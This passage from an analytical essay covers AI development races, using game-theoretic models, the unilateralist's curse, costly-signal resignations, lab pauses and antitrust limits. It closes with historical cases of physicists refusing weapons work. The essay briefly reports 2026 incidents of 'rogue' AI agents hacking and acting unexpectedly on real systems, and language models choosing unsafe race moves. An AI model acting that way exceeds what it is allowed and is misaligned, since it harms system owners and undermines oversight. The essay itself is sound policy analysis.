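| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

In every row, the danger rises with the number of teams and with how much information they have. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead.

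Even in this simple model, one fewer racer does not always make the race safer. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can reduce the risk. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five reduces it from 3.0 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

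### The safe-or-unsafe game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies an older version of the game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In this version, the UNSAFE move is *s* times as fast as the SAFE move and costs less. Players earn a modest income each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A player that has made unsafe moves may suffer a setback that wipes out its winnings, with a probability that rises to *p* if it never plays safe. If an inspector catches a player making an unsafe move, the player loses that round's income.

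Han and colleagues simulate a population of players who tend to copy whoever is earning more. Some always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then repeat their opponent's last move. If the finish is near enough for the prize to outweigh everything else, two thresholds determine what happens.

Safety is better for the players as a group when *p* is above the first threshold, 1 − 1/*s*. If everyone is unsafe, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Safety spreads only if *p* is above the second threshold, 1 − 1/(3*s*), which assumes that a player is equally likely to meet either type. Two players of the same type each win half the prize on average, but an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

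If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off if all played safe, but unsafe play takes over. With *N* players the upper threshold becomes 1 − 1/(*hNs*), where *h* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. It rises to 0.88 for three players and 0.94 for five. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe player, and that player wins.

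When the finish is far off, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and the players can be too cautious for their own good. But Han and colleagues measure only the players' welfare, not the harm an accident would do to people outside the race, so their measure is a poor guide to whether the public should want faster development.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same game on networks in which a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play becomes less common at almost every setting. This suggests that the effect of one firm's conduct depends partly on how many rivals it competes with directly, although the paper did not test what happens when players are removed.

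### Models without an exit

Players cannot leave the race in any of these models. Armstrong and colleagues fix the number of teams in advance. Han and colleagues vary the size of the group, but every member must play SAFE or UNSAFE, and the newer version of the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* has the same two moves. In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five, but Gan chooses the number of labs, and each must do at least a little research. The models can show that a race with fewer teams is usually safer, but not whether any particular team should leave.

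We can add an exit to the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model by assuming that a team that leaves gets what a loser would get. With three teams, *μ* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 47 percent if all three race, and each team's expected payoff is 0.36. If one leaves, the other two become more careful and the risk falls to 20 percent. The team that left can then expect 0.40, so leaving is the better choice even for a team that cares only about its own payoff. If *e* is 0.7, leaving still reduces the risk, from 62 percent to 43, but it lowers the team's expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.17, so a self-interested team stays in.

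Even with an exit, the teams in this model all have the same attitude to safety, as do Gan's labs, though real developers may differ. Han and colleagues include players whose strategy is always to be safe, but they drop it as soon as they start copying someone more successful, so none of them is careful by conviction. A firm that considers itself more careful than its rivals needs to know what happens when a careful racer leaves and less careful ones remain. It also needs to know where its staff and equipment would go, which none of these models covers.

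### Five developers and one refusal

Suppose any one of five developers could build and release a harmful technology, and one of them refuses. If each of the other four independently abstains with probability *q*, the refusal prevents the release only if all four abstain, which has probability *q*⁴.

| Chance that each of the others abstains | Chance that one refusal prevents the technology |
|---|---|
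| 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |

A refusal therefore achieves most where restraint is already common. If each of the other four developers is as likely to build as not, a refusal decides whether the technology gets built only about one time in sixteen. Even that chance could be a strong reason to refuse if the technology might kill millions of people. This figure assumes that the four decide independently. If they rely on the same evidence and always reach the same decision, they all abstain with probability *q*, so the chance at *q* = 0.5 is 50 percent instead of about 6 percent.

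This problem can arise even when nobody is greedy or reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider people who all want what is best for everyone but judge a project's value with some error. If the project is harmful and each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of mistakenly thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. They call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic person decides for everybody. If the project's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the judging error, each person has only a 16 percent chance of thinking it good, but the chance that at least one of four people goes ahead is about 50 percent. A fifth person who correctly refuses therefore prevents the harm only about half the time.

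Their historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, let the group decide, or ask what it would mean if their own judgment turned out to be the deciding one. Someone about to build what four well-informed colleagues have declined to build should suspect that those colleagues saw a problem. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't clearly support the principle, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Lone actors have often been right. The principle also applies to some abstentions. If a treaty needs every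 country's signature, the most pessimistic government can block it for everyone, so that government should also consider whether it is the one making the mistake.

Replaceability can make the curse worse. Suppose each of the five developers would rather nobody built the technology, but each expects another to build it and decides it may as well be first. The claim that someone else will build it is then true, but only because they all believe it. A single developer's refusal would have changed nothing, but if all five had refused, the technology would not exist. MacAskill adds a similar caveat to his career advice, since there would be no charity workers if everyone followed it.

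### When the careful one leaves

A refusal that can't prevent a technology may still affect who builds it. Suppose three equally fast developers are racing, and only the winner can cause a catastrophe. The risk is 5 percent if the careful developer wins and 20 percent if either of the others does. With all three in the race, the risk is (5 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 15 percent. If the careful one leaves and nothing else changes, it rises to 20 percent. This is a composition effect, a change in the average character of the racers when one leaves. It is the main reason for a careful developer to stay.

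But the other two may be racing harder because of the third. If the careful developer's presence raises each rival's risk from 20 percent to *r* percent, the total risk with all three is (5 + 2*r*) / 3 percent. That is more than 20 percent when *r* is above 27.5, in which case everyone is safer without the careful developer.

The threshold depends on how many developers there are.

| Developers in the race, including the careful one | Leaving is better if its presence raises the rivals' risk above |
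|---|---|
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 27.5% |
| 5 | 23.75% |
| 10 | 21.7% |

In a crowded race the careful developer seldom wins, so its caution helps less often, and a small effect on its many rivals is enough to cancel the benefit. The threshold also falls if the developer is only slightly more careful than its rivals. With three developers and a risk of 15 percent if the careful one wins, leaving is better once the rivals' risk passes 22.5 percent. If the careful developer is also the strongest, it will win more often, which raises the threshold, but it may also frighten its rivals more.

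All of this assumes that the careful developer stays careful under pressure and that nobody takes its place. If a developer just like the two rivals replaced the careful one, the composition effect would be the same, but the careful developer's departure might not calm anyone down. How rivals respond to one party's restraint therefore matters as much here as how careful that party is.

Nobody has measured that response well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players chose unsafe moves partly in response to their opponent's moves and partly from fear of falling behind. This makes it plausible that a strong competitor makes others less careful, but a short game with small stakes isn't enough to estimate how much riskier a real company makes its rivals.

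In Gan's scenario, the answer can change with the number of labs. In the example with three developers, the rivals' risk has to fall from 27.5 percent to 20, or by about 27 percent, for the careful developer's departure to break even. Going from three labs to two in Gan's model cuts the risk by about 29 percent, which would narrowly favor leaving. Going from four to three cuts it by only about 7 percent, but a careful developer in a race of four would need a 20 percent cut to justify leaving. Gan's figures are illustrative and his labs are identical, so we can't use them to settle the question for any real company. Nor can we measure the effect directly, because we can't observe the same race both with and without the careful developer.

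## When does one refusal lead others to hold back?

When a party leaves a race, its rivals' response may matter more than the work it withholds. Its refusal might warn them of a danger, reassure a rival that was racing only out of fear, make refusing seem normal, or serve as one side of a bargain. Each of these effects depends on different conditions.

| What the refusal does | What it needs |
|---|---|
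| Warns others | Publicity, a stated reason, and a cost that a bluffer would not pay |
| Reassures a rival | A rival that races out of fear and can check that the refusal is real |
| Sets a norm | Publicity, and a reason that others can apply to themselves |
| Bargains | A condition announced in advance, and a way to verify that each side has met it |

A secret refusal does none of this, which is why the Allies kept racing after Germany had given up on its bomb.

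### A costly warning

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Skeptics suspect AI companies of advertising the dangers of their products to make the products seem powerful. Coxon had a good answer to this, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left after four months, before he owned any of his shares, because Anthropic's employees have to stay six months to own them.

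Political scientists call such an act a costly signal. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes several kinds. They include tying hands, which means making a public promise that would be damaging to break, and sunk costs, such as Coxon's shares, which the sender bears whatever happens later.

A warning is more convincing when a researcher gives something up to make it, because the sacrifice discourages people who don't mean what they say. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a researcher has evidence of serious danger. If researchers lose nothing by speaking up, perhaps 60 percent of those with such evidence would do so, and 30 percent of those without it. A warning then raises the outsider's estimate only to 18 percent. If speaking up means giving up a fortune, the figures might be 30 percent and 3 percent, and a warning raises the estimate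 to 53 percent.

A sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but they can still be wrong. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what it would do as the pressure grew. In a company of about 5,600 people, somebody will probably be alarmed by mistake. If each employee has a one in 1,000 chance of quitting over a false alarm, the chance that at least one will quit is over 99 percent.

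The number of insiders who agree is therefore better evidence than one resignation. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a call for the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). In an early count reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026), the signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. But they risked little by signing, since some of their bosses signed too.

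### Did anyone follow?

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* links this to both Coxon's resignation and the summer's security incidents, in which AI agents behaved unexpectedly on real computer systems. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown. The resignation may have affected the timing of these executives' statements more than their beliefs.

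The training pauses that summer raise the same doubt. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic later revealed a pause of several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that each pause followed incidents involving the company's own models, although some people in the industry credited the staff letter. Anthropic may therefore have been reacting to the same kind of evidence as OpenAI rather than to OpenAI's example.

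*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a clearer case of imitation. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whether or not anyone else did, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. This step was relatively easy to copy because it did not require either company to slow down.

Norms of restraint may spread more easily among scientists than among companies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts biologists, who agreed on precautions for new DNA technologies at the 1975 Asilomar conference, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

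### Reassuring a frightened rival

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise about how to use the technology is different from a promise to stay out of the race, but anyone who wants to reassure a rival by abstaining faces similar problems.

When the prize is very large, a sacrifice is less convincing as a sign of restraint, because a deceiver will give up more to win. Suppose a false show of restraint would make a rival relax and so raise the deceiver's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If the prize is worth 100, the deceiver will give up as much as 20 to put on the show, so only a sacrifice above 20 proves that someone is honest. If the prize is worth 10,000, the sacrifice has to be above 2,000, which may be more than an honest party can give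 up.

Intentions can also change. A government may mean its promise and then lose an election, or find overwhelming power harder to resist than it expected. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for a country to break its promise. They admit that some of these depend on technology that does not exist yet.

Patell and Guest argue that even modest evidence of restraint could be enough to keep a rival from starting a war if the rival doubts that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or expects to catch up within a few years. An abstainer can also reassure rivals more easily than a racer that promises to behave well, because it cannot misuse a technology it does not have. But it still has to show that it is not building the technology in secret and could not quickly restart.

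### The stopping game

A simple game shows how much trust a lab needs in order to stop. Two labs each choose to race or stop, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one lab's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other lab stops | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 5 | 0 |
| Race | 4 or 7 | 2 |

Suppose stopping is worth 5 to a lab if the other lab also stops and 0 if it races, while racing is worth 4 if the other lab stops and 2 if it races. If the other lab stops with probability *p*, stopping is worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Stopping is therefore better when *p* is above two-thirds. One lab's public refusal can lead a rival to stop if it raises the rival's estimate of *p* from 60 percent to 70 percent.

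If racing alone yields 7, racing has an expected value of 2 + 5*p*, which is 2 more than stopping, so even a lab that is certain its rival will stop does better by racing. In general, if racing alone yields *T*, stopping is better only if *p* is above 2 / (7 − *T*), so no level of trust is enough once *T* reaches 5.

A winner-take-all prize raises the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 7. In an ordinary market, a lone racer gets a head start but loses something by hurrying, and the other lab can still enter later. If finishing first also brings power over the other lab, racing alone is worth more than stopping together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among AI developers that no lab can risk stopping alone. That is true in both versions of the game, but only the version with a 7 is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each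 lab does better by racing whatever the other does.

Fear of losing control of the technology can lower the payoff from racing alone from 7 back to 4. Suppose any race, with one racer or two, has a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster that gives each lab a payoff of −8. The payoff from racing alone is then (0.8 × 7) − (0.2 × 8) = 4. The same risk lowers each lab's payoff from 2 to 0 when both race, and lowers the payoff from stopping alone from 0 to −1.6. A lab now does better by stopping if it thinks its rival has more than about a 62 percent chance of stopping.

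In this version, fear still gives neither lab a reason to stop alone, because a lab that stops while its rival races faces the same risk with no chance at the prize. Stopping alone could make sense only if it made the rival's work safer.

### Promises with conditions

A lab can avoid the worst outcome by committing to stop if its rival stops and race if its rival races. If racing alone pays 4, the lab does better than it would by racing when the rival stops, because it gets 5, and no worse when the rival races, because it gets 2 either way. It therefore no longer needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will stop.

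If racing alone is worth 7, the promise works by removing the rival's option to race alone. The first lab will race if the rival does, so the rival has to choose between 5 for stopping and 2 for racing. But each lab is now tempted to say it has stopped and carry on in secret. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, and the race then resumes on equal terms. Cheating is worth 7(1 − *d*) + 2*d* on average, which is less than 5 if *d* is above 0.4. Inspectors who catch half of all cheats would therefore be enough to deter cheating. If racing alone were worth 20, they would have to catch more than 83 percent.

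Some conditional commitments depend on what a model can do rather than on what rivals do. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if its model reaches a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. These can be useful, but they leave a careful developer exposed if its rivals have made no such promise.

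Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why American antitrust law may hinder a joint pause. A company can lawfully pause on its own, but courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without asking whether they had good reasons. The verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause work are also evidence that the companies made an agreement. As a compromise, each lab could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, though Felstead thinks this would still carry some risk.

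Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. Felstead argues that most of the antitrust problem would disappear if Congress required developers to pause at certain thresholds.

### When would a state choose to pause?

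Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that could build superintelligence. Each decides once whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on expert surveys, while a state that pauses and still wins has no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* = 1 means the winner takes all. If either state loses control of its AI, both lose *C*.

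The state with greater capability is more likely to win, but a state can improve its odds by racing while the other pauses. How much this helps depends on *σ*, the uncertainty about the technology. If two states are equally capable, the one that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time when *σ* is 0.1 and 68 percent when *σ* is 0.2.

The next table uses their formulas to show how large *C* must be before one of two equally capable states prefers to pause.

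| Setting | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6 and pause if *C* is above 8.9. Between those values, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, as in the version of the stopping game where racing alone has a payoff of 4. A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes pausing easier.

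When one state is well ahead, the laggard may exploit the leader's restraint. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. The leader pauses even against a racing rival once *C* is above 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6. Between those values, only the leader pauses, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent.

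Roussel and colleagues show that racing is not always in a state's interest, but their model is a weaker argument for a moratorium than it seems. Someone still wins when both states pause, so a "pause" in the model is slower, perfectly safe development. The model also assumes that both states agree on *C*. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and new AI safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control, but none of this shows that *C* has passed any of the thresholds. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it is safe.

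### How people and language models race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence on how people respond to a rival's restraint. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Pairs played at least five rounds of the game of safe and unsafe moves described earlier, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The prize was £2, and a winner who had made only unsafe moves faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent risk of losing everything, depending on the group.

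The results supported neither of the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. After the first round, players made unsafe moves about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, compared with 64 percent when it was 10 percent. Their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how they raced.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that the best predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent's previous move. In its statistical model, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent made an unsafe move as after a safe one. This suggests that both restraint and recklessness can spread between rivals.

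The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just moved safely, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this result barely reached statistical significance, and did so in only one version of the analysis. Being ahead did not have this effect among players who had just moved unsafely. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

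*Humans Are More Diverse* tested language models in the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 17 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and between 73 and 83 percent for Google's Gemini models. The human rate was 56 percent. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk, rather than avoided it, raised its rate of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points.

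The models may not always have understood the game. When the researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the effect of a move correctly only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers told a different story around the same rules.

Laboratory games can show that a rival's behavior sometimes affects how people race, even when the rules and prizes stay the same, but not how strongly a real company would respond. A company answers to investors and regulators, has years to decide, and can negotiate with its rivals or leave the race. None of this was true of the players, and their unsafe moves endangered only their own winnings. The language models' results are even weaker evidence about companies, because one sentence in the instructions can change those results so much.

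### Making refusal cheaper

Few people will refuse if it would end their career, however worried they are. Employers and lawmakers can make refusing easier by protecting conscientious objectors from dismissal and letting them speak. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, according to The Hill. Six of them signed anonymously. Such protection makes each refusal weaker evidence of sincerity, because the refuser gives up less. But it also allows more people to refuse, and the number who do is informative too.

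Institutions can also refuse on behalf of their members. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving committees at universities and funding bodies the power to block transfers and uses of AI research. The vetoes would apply to decisions that institutions now make routinely, such as whether to accept military money, license a model or partner with a defense firm. A committee could act only on set grounds, such as a credible risk of military use or a violation of international law. Researchers could appeal, and the rules would forbid retaliation against anyone who refused. People likely to be harmed by the technology would vote alongside the experts.

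Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the need for a veto with a small model in which holding back earns some prestige but loses funding to competitors. With their default numbers, voluntary restraint settles at 15 percent of the maximum. With a committee veto, restraint rises to whatever level the committee sets, but only because they assume everyone obeys. If one university's committee vetoes a contract, the contract may go to another university, and Sahoo and colleagues concede that hostile interests could capture the committees.

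Another option is a threshold pledge, which takes effect only when enough people have signed. Suppose a project employs 100 engineers and can quickly replace 20. If 10 quit, they lose their jobs and the project continues, but if 40 quit together, it stalls. With a pledge that takes effect at 40 signatures, nobody has to quit until enough others have agreed to, and a lawyer can keep the names secret until then. Public pledges, like the one physicists signed in the 1980s to boycott missile-defense research, let people see who has joined but expose the early signers.

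Threshold pledges don't stop people from leaving the sacrifice to others. An engineer who expects 40 signatures without hers can keep her job and still see the project stall. A higher threshold makes each signature more likely to be needed but the pledge less likely to take effect. At Anthropic, a threshold of a quarter of the staff would have required about 1,400 signatures. At the time of the count, 546 people there had signed the July letter, which did not ask anyone to stop working.

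### Ignored, mocked or exploited

Public refusals and appeals often fail. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute asking all AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. No lab paused, and Felstead suggests that none could be confident the others would follow.

Others may ridicule the warning or doubt the motive behind it. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that US President Donald Trump called the AI companies' safety concerns a "hoax". An analysis published by Fudan University, in Shanghai, argues that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety, including its limits on military use, to strengthen its market position. A warning is less persuasive when the company giving it benefits commercially, even though the benefit doesn't prove the warning false. That is why Coxon's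 lost shares helped his case, and why companies preparing to go public find it harder to be believed.

Exploitation is the most serious danger, because a refusal that nobody copies may leave the race to less careful parties. How much a rival gains depends on the length of the pause. A complete halt of six months would give an equally advanced rival the threefold lead in task length calculated earlier, while a halt of two weeks would give it a lead of only about 9 percent. A developer that wants to test whether others will follow can therefore pause briefly, say publicly what would make it continue the pause, and resume work if nobody responds. A short pause adds little safety by itself, but the developer loses little ground if the others keep racing.

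## What have scientists done when asked to work on weapons?

Scientists refused weapons work long before AI companies began pausing training runs, so we can see what happened in the decades after they refused. The last column of the table lists what happened after each refusal, but the refusal did not always cause it.

| Who | What they refused | Their reason | Who did the work | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
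| Joseph Rotblat, 1944 | To keep working on the atomic bomb | Germany had given up its own | His colleagues | The project tested a bomb within seven months |
| Norbert Wiener, 1947 | To send a missile engineer his wartime paper | Missiles would kill civilians | Other engineers | A public debate |
| Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, 1949 | To endorse a hydrogen bomb program | The weapon was close to genocidal | Edward Teller and others, with some help from Fermi | President Truman went ahead |
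| Hans Bethe, 1950 | To work on the hydrogen bomb | It was immoral and unwise | Teller and others, later joined by Bethe | Recruiters struggled for a time |
| 18 West German physicists, 1957 | To make, test or use nuclear weapons | Their country was safer without them | Nobody in West Germany | West Germany never built a bomb |
| David Parnas, 1985 | To advise on missile defense software | Nobody could ever trust it | The rest of his panel | A public debate |
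| About 6,500 US academics, 1985–86 | To take missile defense money | The shield would fail and speed up the arms race | Contractors, laboratories and other academics | Congress funded less than the president requested |

### Rotblat and the German bomb

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in February 1939 that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he tried to forget the idea because he thought scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German scientists might have fewer scruples and that Hitler could win a war with such a bomb. After Germany overran Poland that September, Rotblat, by then in Liverpool, decided to start work on a bomb. He reasoned that if Hitler got one, the only way to stop him from using it was to have one too and threaten to retaliate.

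In early 1944 Rotblat joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the Manhattan Project was designing the bomb. He soon saw how much effort building it took even for the United States and concluded that Germany was unlikely to succeed, but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. At a dinner that March, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In a 1985 essay excerpted as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat wrote that this shocked him because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the fight against Germany. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its program. "The whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be," he wrote, and he asked to leave.

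When Rotblat said he was leaving the bomb project, security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that parts of the file were fabricated. The head of intelligence conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. His colleagues therefore never heard his real reasons, which might have led some of them to leave too.

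Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of a German bomb. From conversations before and long after he left, Rotblat concluded that they stayed mostly out of "pure and simple scientific curiosity". They wanted to see whether their calculations were right before they debated what to do with the result. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists on the project were content to let others decide how to use their work.

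Historians doubt that Rotblat's departure was as simple as he described. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than his essay suggests, "but no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also finds that his papers contradict parts of his account. James Chadwick, who led the British team, thought having him back in Liverpool would clearly benefit British nuclear physics, and wanted him to collate the data that others brought home from the project. According to Brown, Rotblat resolved to leave academic nuclear physics and campaign against nuclear weapons only after the bombing of Japan, which suggests that he left the project before he broke with the field. None of this shows that he lied about Germany.

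Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project had no known effect on the bomb. Because he left, the United States kept him out until 1964, according to Wilkie and Connor in The Independent. He had far more influence as a campaigner. He helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the conferences.

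### Wiener's protest

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during World War II. After the war, an engineer at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper to use in a guided missile project. Wiener refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately.

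Wiener knew that the engineer could get the paper from the government. "I can only protest pro forma," he wrote, but he was glad of the chance to raise the moral question, and he sent the letter to other scientists so that they could make their own decisions. He also said he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". Withholding future work could have hindered missile builders more than refusing to send the paper did, because they could not get unwritten work from the government.

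Fenwick's *Pure Science* (1947), published in a socialist newspaper, called Wiener's refusal honorable but "of limited utility". In a passage from his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener himself argued that scientists could not suppress the new technology of automatic control. If the scrupulous ones tried, they would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. This composition effect counts against his refusal to publish but not against his letter, since a scientist can warn the public whether or not he keeps working.

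### An offer nobody made

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in hydrogen, and adding more fuel makes it more powerful, without limit. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials called for a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue one. They were led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war. According to the General Advisory Committee's report (1949), none of the eight advisers who met that October endorsed the crash program, although they thought the bomb had a better than even chance of working within five years.

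The committee members disagreed about what to do if the Soviets went ahead. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally and set an example. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but proposed a conditional commitment, in which the president would say that it was wrong to begin such a program and invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. Fermi and Rabi thought this was safe without inspectors, because nobody could perfect the bomb without a test that others would probably detect. If someone cheated, the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

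Harry Truman never made the offer. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) recounts that on January 31, 1950, after a seven-minute meeting, he approved the hydrogen bomb program and ordered officials not to discuss it. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, but its arguments stayed secret, so they could not set an example or start a negotiation.

It is uncertain whether the offer would have worked. In *Hans in War and Peace*, Garwin and Gottfried (2005) cite the memoirs of the Soviet weapons physicist Andrei Sakharov as evidence that his government would never have considered such an agreement. But the United States might have lost little by trying. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the American weapons physicist Herbert York judged that the committee had been basically right. In November 1952, two weeks after its first hydrogen bomb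 test, the United States tested an ordinary fission bomb about 40 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It would therefore have had a formidable deterrent even if the Soviets had built the hydrogen bomb first.

In their proposal, Fermi and Rabi implied that the United States would need the hydrogen bomb if the Soviets built one. As Galison and Bernstein point out, they never explained why, given that they thought atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Fermi's position had shifted repeatedly since the war, and by 1950 he was at Los Alamos helping with calculations for the hydrogen bomb, which he had called evil.

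### Bethe changes his mind

Hans Bethe, a refugee from Nazi Germany, had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during World War II. In the fall of 1949 he seriously considered returning there to work on the hydrogen bomb. After a long talk, he and the physicist Victor Weisskopf agreed that even winning a war fought with hydrogen bombs would not leave "the world we want to preserve". In February 1950 Bethe told the director of Los Alamos that it was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security" to develop the bomb. He added that he might change his mind if war broke out.

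Bethe (1950) explained his reasons to the public in *The Hydrogen Bomb*. He wrote that Americans objected to the Soviet government mainly because of its methods, so they would destroy their own case by resorting to mass slaughter. The only reason he accepted for building the bomb was to deter the Soviets from using theirs. He and 11 other physicists therefore urged the United States to promise never to use it first. He also warned that by announcing its program, the United States had shown the Soviets that it thought the bomb feasible, which "may well have caused them to make the same decision".

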